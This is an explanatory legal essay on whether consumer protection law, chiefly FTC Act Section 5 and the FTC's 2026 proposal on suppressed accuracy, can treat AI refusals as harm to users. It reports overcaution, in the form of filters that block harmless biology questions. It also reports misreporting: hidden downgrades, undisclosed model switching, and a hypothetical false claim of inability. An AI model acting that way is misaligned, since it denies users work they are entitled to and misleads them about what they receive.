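# Can Consumer Protection Law Treat AI Refusals as a Harm to Users?

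## What an AI refusal is and what consumer protection law covers

An AI refusal happens when a model could do what a user asked but declines to do some or all of it. In June 2026 The Verge, a technology news site, asked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released as its most capable public model, to explain what mitochondria are. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and are a standard topic in high-school biology. Fable 5 did not answer, and the system passed the question to an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could answer nearly all such questions in full, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). The system also rerouted questions about hay fever, asthma drugs and the cell membrane. Business Insider encountered similar blocks, according to Silicon Canals.

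Several facts suggest that the person asking did not suffer a legal wrong. Users of Anthropic's own app saw a notice that the model had switched, the company had announced the filters at launch, and the older model's answer was probably good enough. But a subscriber who pays for the strongest model and asks it a harmless question has not received what they paid for, at least for that question. Consumer protection law, which governs how businesses may treat their customers, does not clearly settle the matter, because legislators wrote most of it decades before anyone sold a product that could decline a request.

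### Four kinds of refusal

Most of the legal theories depend on what the user knew, so it helps to sort refusals by what the company lets the user see.

An open refusal comes with a reason. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for two later models, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to write out its full internal reasoning and has the request blocked outright. The block guards against distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The announced switch in the mitochondria case is also an open refusal, because the model the user picked declined, the user was told, and a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's users can turn the substitution off. The conversation then pauses, and they can rephrase the question or send it to the weaker model themselves.

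Even when a refusal is open, the user may not understand what caused it. Anthropic's filters scan everything the model takes in, including uploaded files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development filters stopped before the model had produced any output, and it charged separately for a substitute answer. Its stated reason was to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge is useful for a legal claim because it gives the user a financial loss, though a small one.

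A partial answer gives some of what the user asked for and marks what is missing. IT之家 reported that when The Verge asked Fable 5 about TNT, the model briefly described the explosive but left out how to make it on safety grounds. If such an answer mentions the omission, the user knows to look elsewhere. If it doesn't, and the user is unaware that there was more to tell, the omission is a silent restriction.

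Silent restrictions are limits on the output that the user is not told about, such as a deliberately weaker answer, an avoided topic or an unannounced switch to another model. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that, at launch, the model weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Users still got a reply, with no sign that it had been weakened. Anthropic had described the limits as "not visible to the user" in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

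That paragraph makes it harder to classify the practice as covert, because anyone could have read it. But few users would, and even those who had could not tell which of their own answers Anthropic had weakened. The practice would also be hard for users to prove, since a deliberately weak answer can look identical to an ordinary bad one. The public learned of it only because the company had written it down.

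When a company suspends an account, it stops serving the user altogether, typically because it believes the user broke its terms. It refuses even requests it would answer for anyone else. The dispute is more about the contract than about any particular answer. The main questions are what happens to the unused part of a subscription and whether the company owes the user an explanation or an appeal.

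### How companies produce refusals

Refusals can enter a product at several points, and the point of entry affects how easily anyone can show that the company chose them.

The earliest source of refusals is training. After its first round of training, a language model reproduces patterns in text and is a poor tool for most tasks. Developers then put it through post-training, which teaches it to answer questions and take turns in a conversation. One common technique is to collect people's preferences among outputs and train the model on them, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF explain in a filing with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). If the examples and ratings favour declining a request for a nerve agent recipe, the model learns to decline that request and similar ones. Some of the similar requests will be harmless,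 which is one source of over-refusal. Companies also write down how a model should behave, sometimes as a list of prohibited uses and sometimes as a long statement of principles, and build training examples from the text.

The three advocacy groups argue that because nobody can make a useful model without such choices, there is no "unaltered" model against which the government could measure a distortion. This argument is hard to dispute for behaviour that comes from post-training. It is weaker for filters outside the model, because a company can switch a filter off and compare the results.

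Such a filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's guide for software developers distinguishes a block by a filter from a refusal by the model itself, although the developer's software receives both under the label "refusal". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company builds a classifier. Staff write rules that separate permitted from blocked content, use the rules to produce training data, and then train and test the classifier. They also leave a safety margin of requests that the filter blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

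At launch the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic chose this deliberately because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the filter improved. By August 2026 it had rewritten the rules with advice from inside and outside experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology questions that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic knew the filter would block legitimate questions, accepted that and published its reasons, so a lawyer doesn't have to infer from the pattern of answers that the choice was deliberate.

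Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a tutoring app. That company, the operator, adds its own instructions, which may limit the model to discussing algebra. The operator also has some control over how refusals appear. On Anthropic's developer platform, automatic switching between models is off until the operator sets it up, and the note recording which model answered goes to the operator's software. The operator decides whether to show users that note. Users may therefore never learn of a switch that Anthropic disclosed to the operator, and a user with a complaint may have two companies to consider.

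Finally, developers can remove material from the training data so that a model never learns, for instance, how to write certain kinds of attack code. This isn't strictly a refusal, since the model cannot do what the user asked. But the company has still limited the product on purpose, and the user can't easily tell whether the model is unable to do the task or is refusing to.

### Section 5 and its enforcement

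In the United States, the central text is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). A practice that is either unfair or deceptive violates it. The FTC (2025), in an overview of its powers, describes a deceptive practice as one that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material to the consumer's choices. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company that prominently discloses its filters may therefore face little risk of a deception claim but still face an unfairness claim.

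Section 5 covers most businesses, with exceptions for banks, airlines and common carriers that federal transport and communications statutes already regulate. Because of the last exception, if Congress brought AI companies under a common carrier statute, with a duty to serve everyone, the FTC might lose its Section 5 power over the services that statute covered.

*Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* notes that private litigants cannot enforce the Act. A user whom Fable 5 refused can complain to the FTC, but the agency decides whether a case would serve the public interest. If it proceeds, it has several routes, which differ mainly in whether they can require the company to pay money.

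| Route | What the FTC needs | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative case, Section 5(b) | Proof before an administrative law judge that the practice is unfair or deceptive | An order to stop |
| Penalties against the same company, Section 5(l) | A final order and a breach of it | Civil penalties and further injunctions |
| Penalties against other companies, Section 5(m)(1)(B) | A final order from a litigated case, and proof that the other company actually knew the practice was unlawful | Civil penalties |
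| Consumer redress, Section 19 | A final order, and proof that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Compensation for consumers |
| Federal court, Section 13(b) | Reason to believe that a company is breaking or about to break the law, and proof at trial for a permanent injunction | An injunction, but no money |
| Trade regulation rule, Section 18 | Reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and a rulemaking with informal hearings | A binding rule, with penalties for knowing violations and redress for consumers |

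eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), part of the online edition of federal regulations, lists a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. When a company keeps disobeying an order, each day counts as a separate violation.

Until 2021, the FTC usually recovered money for consumers by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b). The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case about deceptive payday loans in which a lower court had ordered payment of $1.27 billion. The Court held unanimously that Section 13(b), which mentions only injunctions, does not authorise restitution. The remaining route for a first violation of Section 5 is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must win its administrative case, wait for the order to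 become final and then bring a second suit under Section 19, where it must meet the "dishonest or fraudulent" standard.

That standard would be a serious obstacle in most refusal cases. The FTC would probably struggle to show that any reasonable company would have recognised an openly announced biology filter as dishonest. It would have a better chance with a secret downgrade. A first case would more likely end in an order about future conduct, such as a requirement to disclose a restriction, with penalties only if the company disobeys. Many companies settle and accept such an order without admitting liability. If the FTC instead won a fully litigated order, it could serve that order on rival AI companies and seek penalties from any that knowingly continued the same practice.

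### What a policy statement can do

In July 2026 the FTC took a milder step than any of these. It voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, with comments due by the end of the month. It relies on the ban on deception.

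A general statement of policy announces in advance how an agency intends to use its discretion. It does not have the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *General Policy Statements* (2016) explains, so an agency may issue one without the notice and comment procedure that binding rules require. A company cannot violate a policy statement as such, and the FTC would still have to prove, case by case, that the company's conduct violated Section 5. But because the statement is not binding, courts often will not hear a challenge to it until the agency acts on it, which can leave companies facing a doubtful reading of the law for some time without a ruling.

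Judges can also disagree with the reading. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), courts interpret statutes such as Section 5 without deferring to the agency. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, argues that an industry-wide duty would need a rulemaking under Section 18. Policy statements can still matter, though. The working definition of deception comes from one the FTC issued in 1983, and it carries authority today because the Commission and the courts have applied it in many cases.

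### State laws and decided cases

States also have their own consumer protection statutes. Most of them either expressly follow the FTC Act or are interpreted similarly, according to the legal handbook chapter *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*. The main difference is that state attorneys general enforce these laws and many of the statutes also let consumers sue, so a user who wants a personal remedy for a refusal will usually have to rely on state law.

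No statute in either layer names AI refusals as a wrong. A claimant has to present the refusal as a wrong the law already recognizes: a misleading claim, an unfair practice, a service that falls short of what the customer bought, or a breach of a duty to serve. The FTC's earlier AI cases help only partly. Those that Sayyed lists, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado, concerned companies' claims about how well their products performed. Claims in such cases include that an AI system can replace a lawyer or detect weapons. The FTC could compare an advertisement with a product that did not live up to it. In a refusal case, the product is able to do the task, so the FTC would have to show that the company had led users to expect that it would.

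## When a refusal can be deceptive

Whether a company led its users to expect an answer depends on what it says, what it leaves out and how it sells the product. Under the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), which draws on the agency's earlier cases, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

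The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived by the claim. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) cites a federal appeals court for this, though the filing otherwise opposes the agency's current plans for AI. Sayyed notes that motive doesn't matter either. A company that restricts its model to prevent bioterrorism can still deceive users about the restriction.

### Claims and omissions

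An express claim states something outright, so the FTC can identify it from the wording alone. If a company advertises that its model answers questions on every topic in high-school biology, and a filter blocks questions about mitochondria, the claim is false. An implied claim is one that consumers infer. The maker of Listerine printed on the label that the mouthwash killed germs by the million, directly before a phrase about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the two together implied that Listerine could prevent and cure colds.

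The FTC needs more evidence to prove an implied claim when the claim is harder to see in the advertisement itself. In *Kraft* (1992), a federal appeals court let the FTC rely on its own reading of advertisements for cheese slices because the implied claim about their calcium was reasonably clear. The FTC had taken the same approach in *Thompson Medical* (1984), a case about Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream that contained no aspirin. When the meaning is less clear, the FTC needs outside evidence of what consumers understand, such as a survey, expert opinion or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took from it. Sayyed, who traces this line of cases, also cites *ECM BioFilms* (2017), in which the FTC used consumer surveys to establish an implied claim about biodegradable plastic.

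Most AI advertising would probably need such evidence. Consumers may take a promise of access to a company's most capable model to mean that the model will answer harmless questions, or only that it does well on the questions it answers. A survey could show which reading is common. In its 2026 proposal, the FTC instead presumes that consumers in general share one expectation.

A company can also mislead by leaving something out. A half-truth is a true statement that creates a false belief because it omits a qualification. For example, a company might advertise its model's top score on a biology test without mentioning that a filter blocks most biology questions. The circumstances of a sale can also create a false belief, even without a statement. In *Peacock Buick*, a dealer sold nearly new used cars without revealing how earlier users had treated them. The FTC reasoned that when such a car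 costs close to the list price, some buyers will assume that nobody has used it in a way that seriously lowers its value. A subscriber who pays full price for a premium model but gets answers from a cheaper one could make a similar argument.

Silence alone is usually not deceptive. The FTC dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because the agency's lawyers had not shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made the crafts by hand. The FTC also accepts that a seller can sometimes lawfully omit information that would have helped consumers. So a company has probably not deceived anyone if it sells a chatbot without mentioning refusals or promising anything that refusals would contradict. If that silence harms users, the FTC has to use its unfairness power instead.

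### What reasonable users expect

A practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. When an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But the FTC does not protect people from every misreading. Its example is the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

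Anyone who has used a chatbot for a while has probably seen it refuse a request. Reasonable users probably don't expect it to write instructions for making a nerve agent, but they are more likely to be surprised if it won't discuss hay fever. The FTC would therefore have to ask what users expect for a particular kind of request, and the answer will change as people get used to these products. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the agency judges it from the perspective of an ordinary member of that group. A software developer who reads technical documentation for work may know about limits that a school pupil doesn't.

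The FTC generally leaves puffery alone because ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. Sayyed counts several AI slogans as puffery, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". That seems right, since it is hard to imagine a test that would prove either false. He also includes "truth-seeking AI companion", used for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, a filing by the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research centre, quotes a longer version that also promises "unfiltered answers", and argues that this too resembles puffery.

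The longer version is a harder case. Because companies commonly put filters on their chatbots, "unfiltered" has a fairly plain meaning, and a user who ran into an undisclosed filter could reasonably call the word false. The FTC has rejected a puffery defence for similar language. It found that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

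### When a restriction is material

The FTC presumes that express claims are material because it assumes companies advertise what they think buyers care about. It also presumes this of implied claims that the seller intended, and of omissions when the seller knew or should have known that an ordinary buyer would need the information. The same presumption covers facts about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost. A company can offer evidence against any of these presumptions. For other implied claims, the agency has promised to take special care and may need evidence that consumers think the point is important. Such evidence could be a survey or the fact that people pay more for a product with the feature.

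AI companies' price lists may provide that evidence. If a company charges more for access to a stronger model, buyers presumably care which model answers them. The FTC also takes consumers' preferences as given, so users who liked an older model for its warmer style would not have to prove it was better.

It is harder to show that a restriction is material when it rarely applies. Sayyed urges particular caution where a distortion affects only some outputs. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5 to affect very few requests, so most subscribers would never have encountered them. But the limits mainly affected AI researchers and developers, some of whom might have chosen a different model if they had known. The FTC could show materiality much more easily if it judged the practice from their perspective. It might not take that perspective, because Anthropic sold the same model to everyone.

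### When a disclosure is good enough

A company can avoid deception by telling consumers about a limit, if they are likely to notice and understand the disclosure. The FTC looks at the overall impression. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people glance only at the headline. Fine print often fails for the same reason, although the agency once accepted it for a detail of limited relevance. If a misleading claim attracted the customer, the company may have broken the law even if it told the truth before the customer paid.

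In November 2026 a federal court in California considered similar questions about an AI subscription. Karl Kahn had filed *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026) in June over the marketing of the two Claude Max plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month. Anthropic advertised them as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan, which costs up to $20. The multiples were correct for each five-hour session, but subscribers also had weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion. By the plaintiffs' calculation for one model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave six times.

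In *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, Magistrate Judge Tse (2026) found the advertising plausibly misleading because customers paid by the month and could reasonably understand the multiples as monthly. Anthropic pointed out that its website disclosed the session and weekly limits, and one of the main sales pages had an asterisk after "more usage". The judge was not persuaded, because the explanation that the multiples applied per session was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Courthouse News report.

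The ruling covers only usage limits and California law, and at this early stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He also dismissed several of their claims. Even so, if a help page two clicks from the sales page may not be enough to explain a usage limit, the one paragraph about hidden limits in Fable 5's long safety document looks like a weak defence.

### What companies tell users about refusals

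Terms of service mostly lower expectations. The International Center for Law & Economics collected warnings from several companies. OpenAI writes that accuracy "will never reach 100%", Anthropic warns of "material inaccuracies", and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. The center concludes that reasonable consumers have little basis to expect perfect accuracy. This is a good answer to a user who received a mistaken reply, but a poor one to a user who received a deliberately weak reply, because warnings about errors don't disclose that the company sometimes lowers the quality on purpose.

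Usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a product, give some notice of refusals. Someone who reads that a company forbids work on biological weapons can expect the model to decline such requests. But that person has little reason to expect it to refuse a question about asthma drugs.

Some companies publish rules for their models' behaviour that address refusals. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be open, by default, about not following an instruction in full. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution goes further. Under it, Claude need not always give a reason for declining, but it should make clear that it is declining and should not pass off a watered-down answer as its best work. Five months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits that produced watered-down answers.

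A deception claim based on that mismatch would face several objections. Both documents largely describe what the companies want their models to do, and a model can fall short of an aim even if the company was honest about it. Anthropic could also argue that the constitution covers Claude's own choices, not limits the company imposes. And few subscribers are likely to have read the constitution before they paid. But the first objection is much weaker when a company deliberately builds a system that does the opposite of its published aim. The FTC treats even a statement of opinion as deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold that opinion.

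Executives sometimes make more definite promises than the formal documents contain. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT without a transition period. After users objected, it restored one of them, GPT-4o, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model (Willison, 2025). "Plenty" is vague, but an overnight withdrawal would clearly break the promise. A model's name on the screen is also a factual claim, and it is false if a different model wrote the answer.

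Some promises concern the restrictions themselves. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive claims about safety, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In its own complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and alleges that the product helped mass shooters and encouraged suicide. Neither state has proved its case, but the suits show that a company faces legal risk in both directions. It may deceive users by advertising strong safeguards if the model answers too much, or by advertising broad abilities if the model answers too little.

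### One refusal in four versions

Suppose a biology teacher pays $20 a month for an AI service and asks for a worksheet on how the flu virus enters a cell. The model could write a good one, but the company restricts answers about viruses. The strength of the teacher's case depends on what the company tells them.

| Version | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|
| Open refusal | A notice that the service restricts questions about viruses |
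| Broken promise | The same notice, after an advertisement that promised help with all of high-school biology |
| False inability | A reply that the model has no information on how viruses enter cells |
| Silent downgrade | A thin worksheet from a weaker model, under the name of the model the teacher chose |

When a service refuses openly, its notice is true and the teacher can look for help elsewhere at once. The teacher's only possible complaint is that they didn't know about the restriction when they subscribed and might not have done so if they had. Since the company didn't claim otherwise, the FTC would have to show that buyers assume the service covers such topics. That might be possible for a product sold specifically to schools, but it would be much harder for a general chatbot.

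The broken promise is the simplest case to prove. The advertisement made a false express claim, which the FTC presumes was material. The later notice does not help the company much, because the teacher had already paid. But the FTC would be objecting to the advertisement, so the company could rewrite it and keep the restriction.

In the false inability version, the company's product gives the teacher false information about itself. This can matter even though the teacher has already subscribed, because the FTC considers the whole course of dealing and counts effects on conduct other than the purchase. For example, it once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters. A teacher who believes the reply may give up on a task that the product would have completed if the request had been worded differently, or pay for another product.

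The exact words would matter. Many people probably take "I can't help with that" to mean that the model is not allowed to, and in that sense it is not false. "I have no information about this" can't be read that way. The FTC would also want to know why the model gave the reply, since language models make mistakes about their own abilities. Intent is not an element of deception, but in its 2026 proposal the agency separates design choices from technical errors, a distinction that Sayyed supports. So it would look for training examples or instructions that taught the model to give a false excuse.

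Applying the FTC's deception test to refusals also raises a constitutional issue, because a chatbot's reply to a paying customer may not be commercial speech. When the FTC (2016) applied the test to the format of advertisements, it limited the policy to commercial speech.

The silent downgrade gives the teacher a strong claim. The name on the screen is false, the company charges the price of the better model, and the quality of the answers is central to what it sells. The company should have known that a customer who selects a particular model wants that model. If the screen showed no name, the FTC would have to rely on an omission, but it could still argue, as in *Peacock Buick*, that the price led buyers to expect the better product.

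Hiding the downgrade also weakens a common argument against enforcement. The FTC looks closely before it brings a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who disappoints its customers will lose them. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit this description, though he accepts that some outputs are harder to judge. But a teacher who receives a thin worksheet and doesn't know that a better one was available may blame their own request, or assume that AI isn't good at biology. That makes them less likely to switch to a competitor.

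The strength of a deception claim depends heavily on whether the company concealed the restriction. The open refusal and the silent downgrade involve the same restriction, imposed for the same reason. Yet the teacher who is openly refused has almost no deception claim despite getting no worksheet, while the teacher who is given a silently downgraded worksheet has a good claim even though the worksheet is of some use. Deception law therefore gives a company a strong reason to announce its restrictions but very little reason to remove them.

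### Disputes over silent switching

The best-known dispute of this kind began in September 2025, when OpenAI started sending some ChatGPT messages with emotionally or legally sensitive content to a more cautious model. According to Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, many of those who complained were paying customers. They could not turn the switching off, and it was not clear to them when it happened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system worked message by message and only temporarily. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

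That is a thin disclosure. The Decoder also reported that the switch became obvious only to users who asked about it, and someone who has picked a model from a menu has no particular reason to ask. Turley's public statement helped people who read it, but many subscribers presumably did not.

Users disagreed about which model name ChatGPT displayed, and the legal case could depend on which account is right. One customer wrote in a forum post, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, that ChatGPT still displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering. Another, equally angry about the replacement, wrote in *There’s been no official announcement, no consent* that "GPT-5" appeared under the replies. Perhaps the two saw different versions of the interface. If the first account is right, OpenAI displayed a false statement about its product. If the second is right, OpenAI disclosed the switch, although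 the customer still did not get the model they had selected.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025), a pseudonymous user, examined 48 exchanges to try to work out what triggered the switching. A plain request to condense the last reply went to the model the user had chosen, but a similar request that began with praise and addressed the chatbot by a name the user had given it went to the safety model. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would reroute conversations that showed "acute distress". Lex argued that the real practice was much broader and could be deceptive under Australian law. The evidence is slight because it comes from one person's chats, which Lex sorted with the help of another AI model. But if the pattern was common, OpenAI's announcement was something like a half-truth, because it disclosed the switching but understated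 how often it would happen.

The complaints continued for months. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, many of them about the safety router.

Switching between models is not always a restriction. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune (2025) that he believed, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models. Users complained about uneven results, but a company that openly sells a product with a router has at least told customers that more than one model may answer. The September complaints are stronger where the user had selected a specific model.

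In 2026 customers began taking similar complaints to court. A proposed class action filed in June accuses Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, of sharply cutting access to its Deep Research feature for subscribers who paid $20 a month. The plaintiffs also allege that Perplexity sent their queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure, according to the Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026). Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* adds that the cuts allegedly came partway through fixed subscription terms. The allegations are unproven, but they closely resemble the silent downgrade in the teacher example. The main difference is that the plaintiffs describe a general reduction in service, whereas the teacher's company restricted one topic for safety.

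A second proposed class action, filed by Isabelo Pascual against Anthropic, shows how hard it can be to tell a restriction from a fault. Pascual alleges that the company charged subscribers full price for a worse service in the spring of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers*, 2026). Part of the complaint concerns a deliberate change in March that used up customers' allowances faster at busy times. The rest concerns technical problems that weakened the reasoning of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

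Fortune (2026) reported in April that users had already accused Anthropic of not being open about the decline. The company rejected this and told Fortune that the problems had "specific technical causes", which it had fully documented and fixed. If so, nobody at Anthropic chose to give users weaker answers, and a deception claim would depend on when the company learned of the faults and what it told paying subscribers.

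## The FTC's 2026 proposal on suppressed accuracy

The customers who sued Anthropic and Perplexity compare the service they received with what each company told them. In its July 2026 proposal, the FTC instead relies on a general promise. It believes AI companies have led users to expect that their systems aim to give the best possible output. If the agency is right, a company could deceive users by quietly restricting a model, even if it never advertised anything about refusals.

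### How the proposal came about

The proposal began with a dispute about state law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which favours one national set of AI rules over separate state rules. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but a federal statute can displace a state law that conflicts with it (preemption). Section 7 of the order therefore directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts state laws that require companies to alter "the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency had 90 days, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

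This origin helps explain what the FTC wrote. The agency needed a reading of Section 5 under which a company deceives its customers when it changes a model's answers to satisfy a state. A reading broad enough to cover those changes also covers many refusals, although the president's instruction was not about refusals.

The 90 days ran out in March 2026. That month TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, called on the FTC to seek public comment before issuing a statement. The agency asked for comments when it released its five-page draft on 1 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41638). The law firm BCLP (2026), in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, called the request a "curious step", because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give. In the FTC's announcement, chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

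At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the FTC's text as a proposal. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have been finalized, withdrawn or used in an enforcement case. On 30 September the conservative news site Townhall reported that the FTC had begun investigating leading AI companies to promote accountability and consumer safety (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*). The investigation may or may not cover undisclosed restrictions.

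### The FTC's argument

The FTC first quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concludes that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that every system is meant to "produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". This is a claim about effort, and the FTC accepts that companies say they strive for complete accuracy but do not guarantee it. Sayyed thinks this concession weakens the agency's reading of the advertisements. But it also helps the agency, because a company accused of breaking a promise to try can't easily defend itself by pointing to a warning that its model makes mistakes. A model can make mistakes even when it is built to produce the best output possible.

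The FTC next infers that users expect AI systems to be accurate by default. It argues that people have learned to trust these systems with questions about education, health, money and relationships, and cites a figure that they accept outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads this expectation as the draft's central assumption. The FTC recognises that a system also has to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and that a user who asks for a short story wants something untrue.

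Under the FTC's draft, a company breaks the promise when it steers its system "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those that users set or reasonably expect (quoted in Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). One example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Another is a company that builds undisclosed "equity" goals into its system. Reuters's *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies may also violate Section 5 by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

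The FTC considers such steering material because customers may spend money on a product that falls short of its advertising, or trust answers that the company has deliberately made worse. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the agency treats the steering the same whether the company's motive is profit, public pressure, employees' politics or compliance with state law.

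Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avert deception by truthfully disclosing its model's aims, if it makes clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones consumers asked for or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service or a single notice in fine print is not enough. The further the practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice has to be. Steptoe points out that the FTC gives little guidance on what wording would be enough.

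So the FTC would not forbid steering as such. A company could sell a model with a strong political slant, or one that refuses to discuss politics at all, if it told customers clearly enough.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The FTC cites a Forbes article by Ted Ladd, published on 5 March 2026, for its figure on fact-checking. According to the headline, Anthropic found that 91% of users do not fact-check AI. The finding probably comes from the AI Fluency Index, a study that Anthropic (2026) had published ten days earlier. Its researchers used an AI model to look for 11 kinds of behaviour, including fact-checking, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

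If that is the source, the FTC has read too much into it. The researchers could record only checks that appeared in the conversation. A user who looked up a claim in a textbook, ran the code or already knew the answer would have counted as not checking, and Anthropic lists this among the study's limitations. The researchers also counted conversations rather than people, studied only one company's service, and thought their sample probably leaned towards early adopters.

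"Accept" is also a strong word for what these users did. In 85.7% of the conversations, they built on earlier replies to refine their work. Refining a draft is different from verifying it, so they may still have rarely checked facts. But the study doesn't show that people take whatever a chatbot gives them.

Even a sound figure, Sayyed observes, might show that consumers rely on AI outputs but would not show what they believe about the aims of training. People might leave an answer unchecked because they expect a system to weigh accuracy against safety, legality and tone. An open refusal gives users no answer to check, so the figure matters mainly for silent restrictions, where users who seldom check answers are less likely to notice that one has been weakened on purpose.

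### Which refusals the proposal would reach

The FTC wrote mostly about slanted answers, but its definition of steering depends on whose objectives the system pursues, so it can also cover a system that withholds an answer without saying anything false about the world. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC's examples include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. A chatbot that a company trained to change the subject whenever someone asked about abortion would fit that description.

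In footnote 40, the FTC exempts refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as fraud and defamation, and also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. In footnote 46, it distinguishes deliberate design from errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as true. A company can still deceive its customers by exaggerating how rarely its model makes such errors.

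Many refusals that annoy users fall under neither footnote. An explanation of mitochondria is ordinary lawful speech, and a biology filter is not a cybersecurity measure. Footnote 40 therefore does not clearly cover the filter on Fable 5, even though Anthropic built it to prevent weapons development. Anthropic would have to rely on the notices it gave users.

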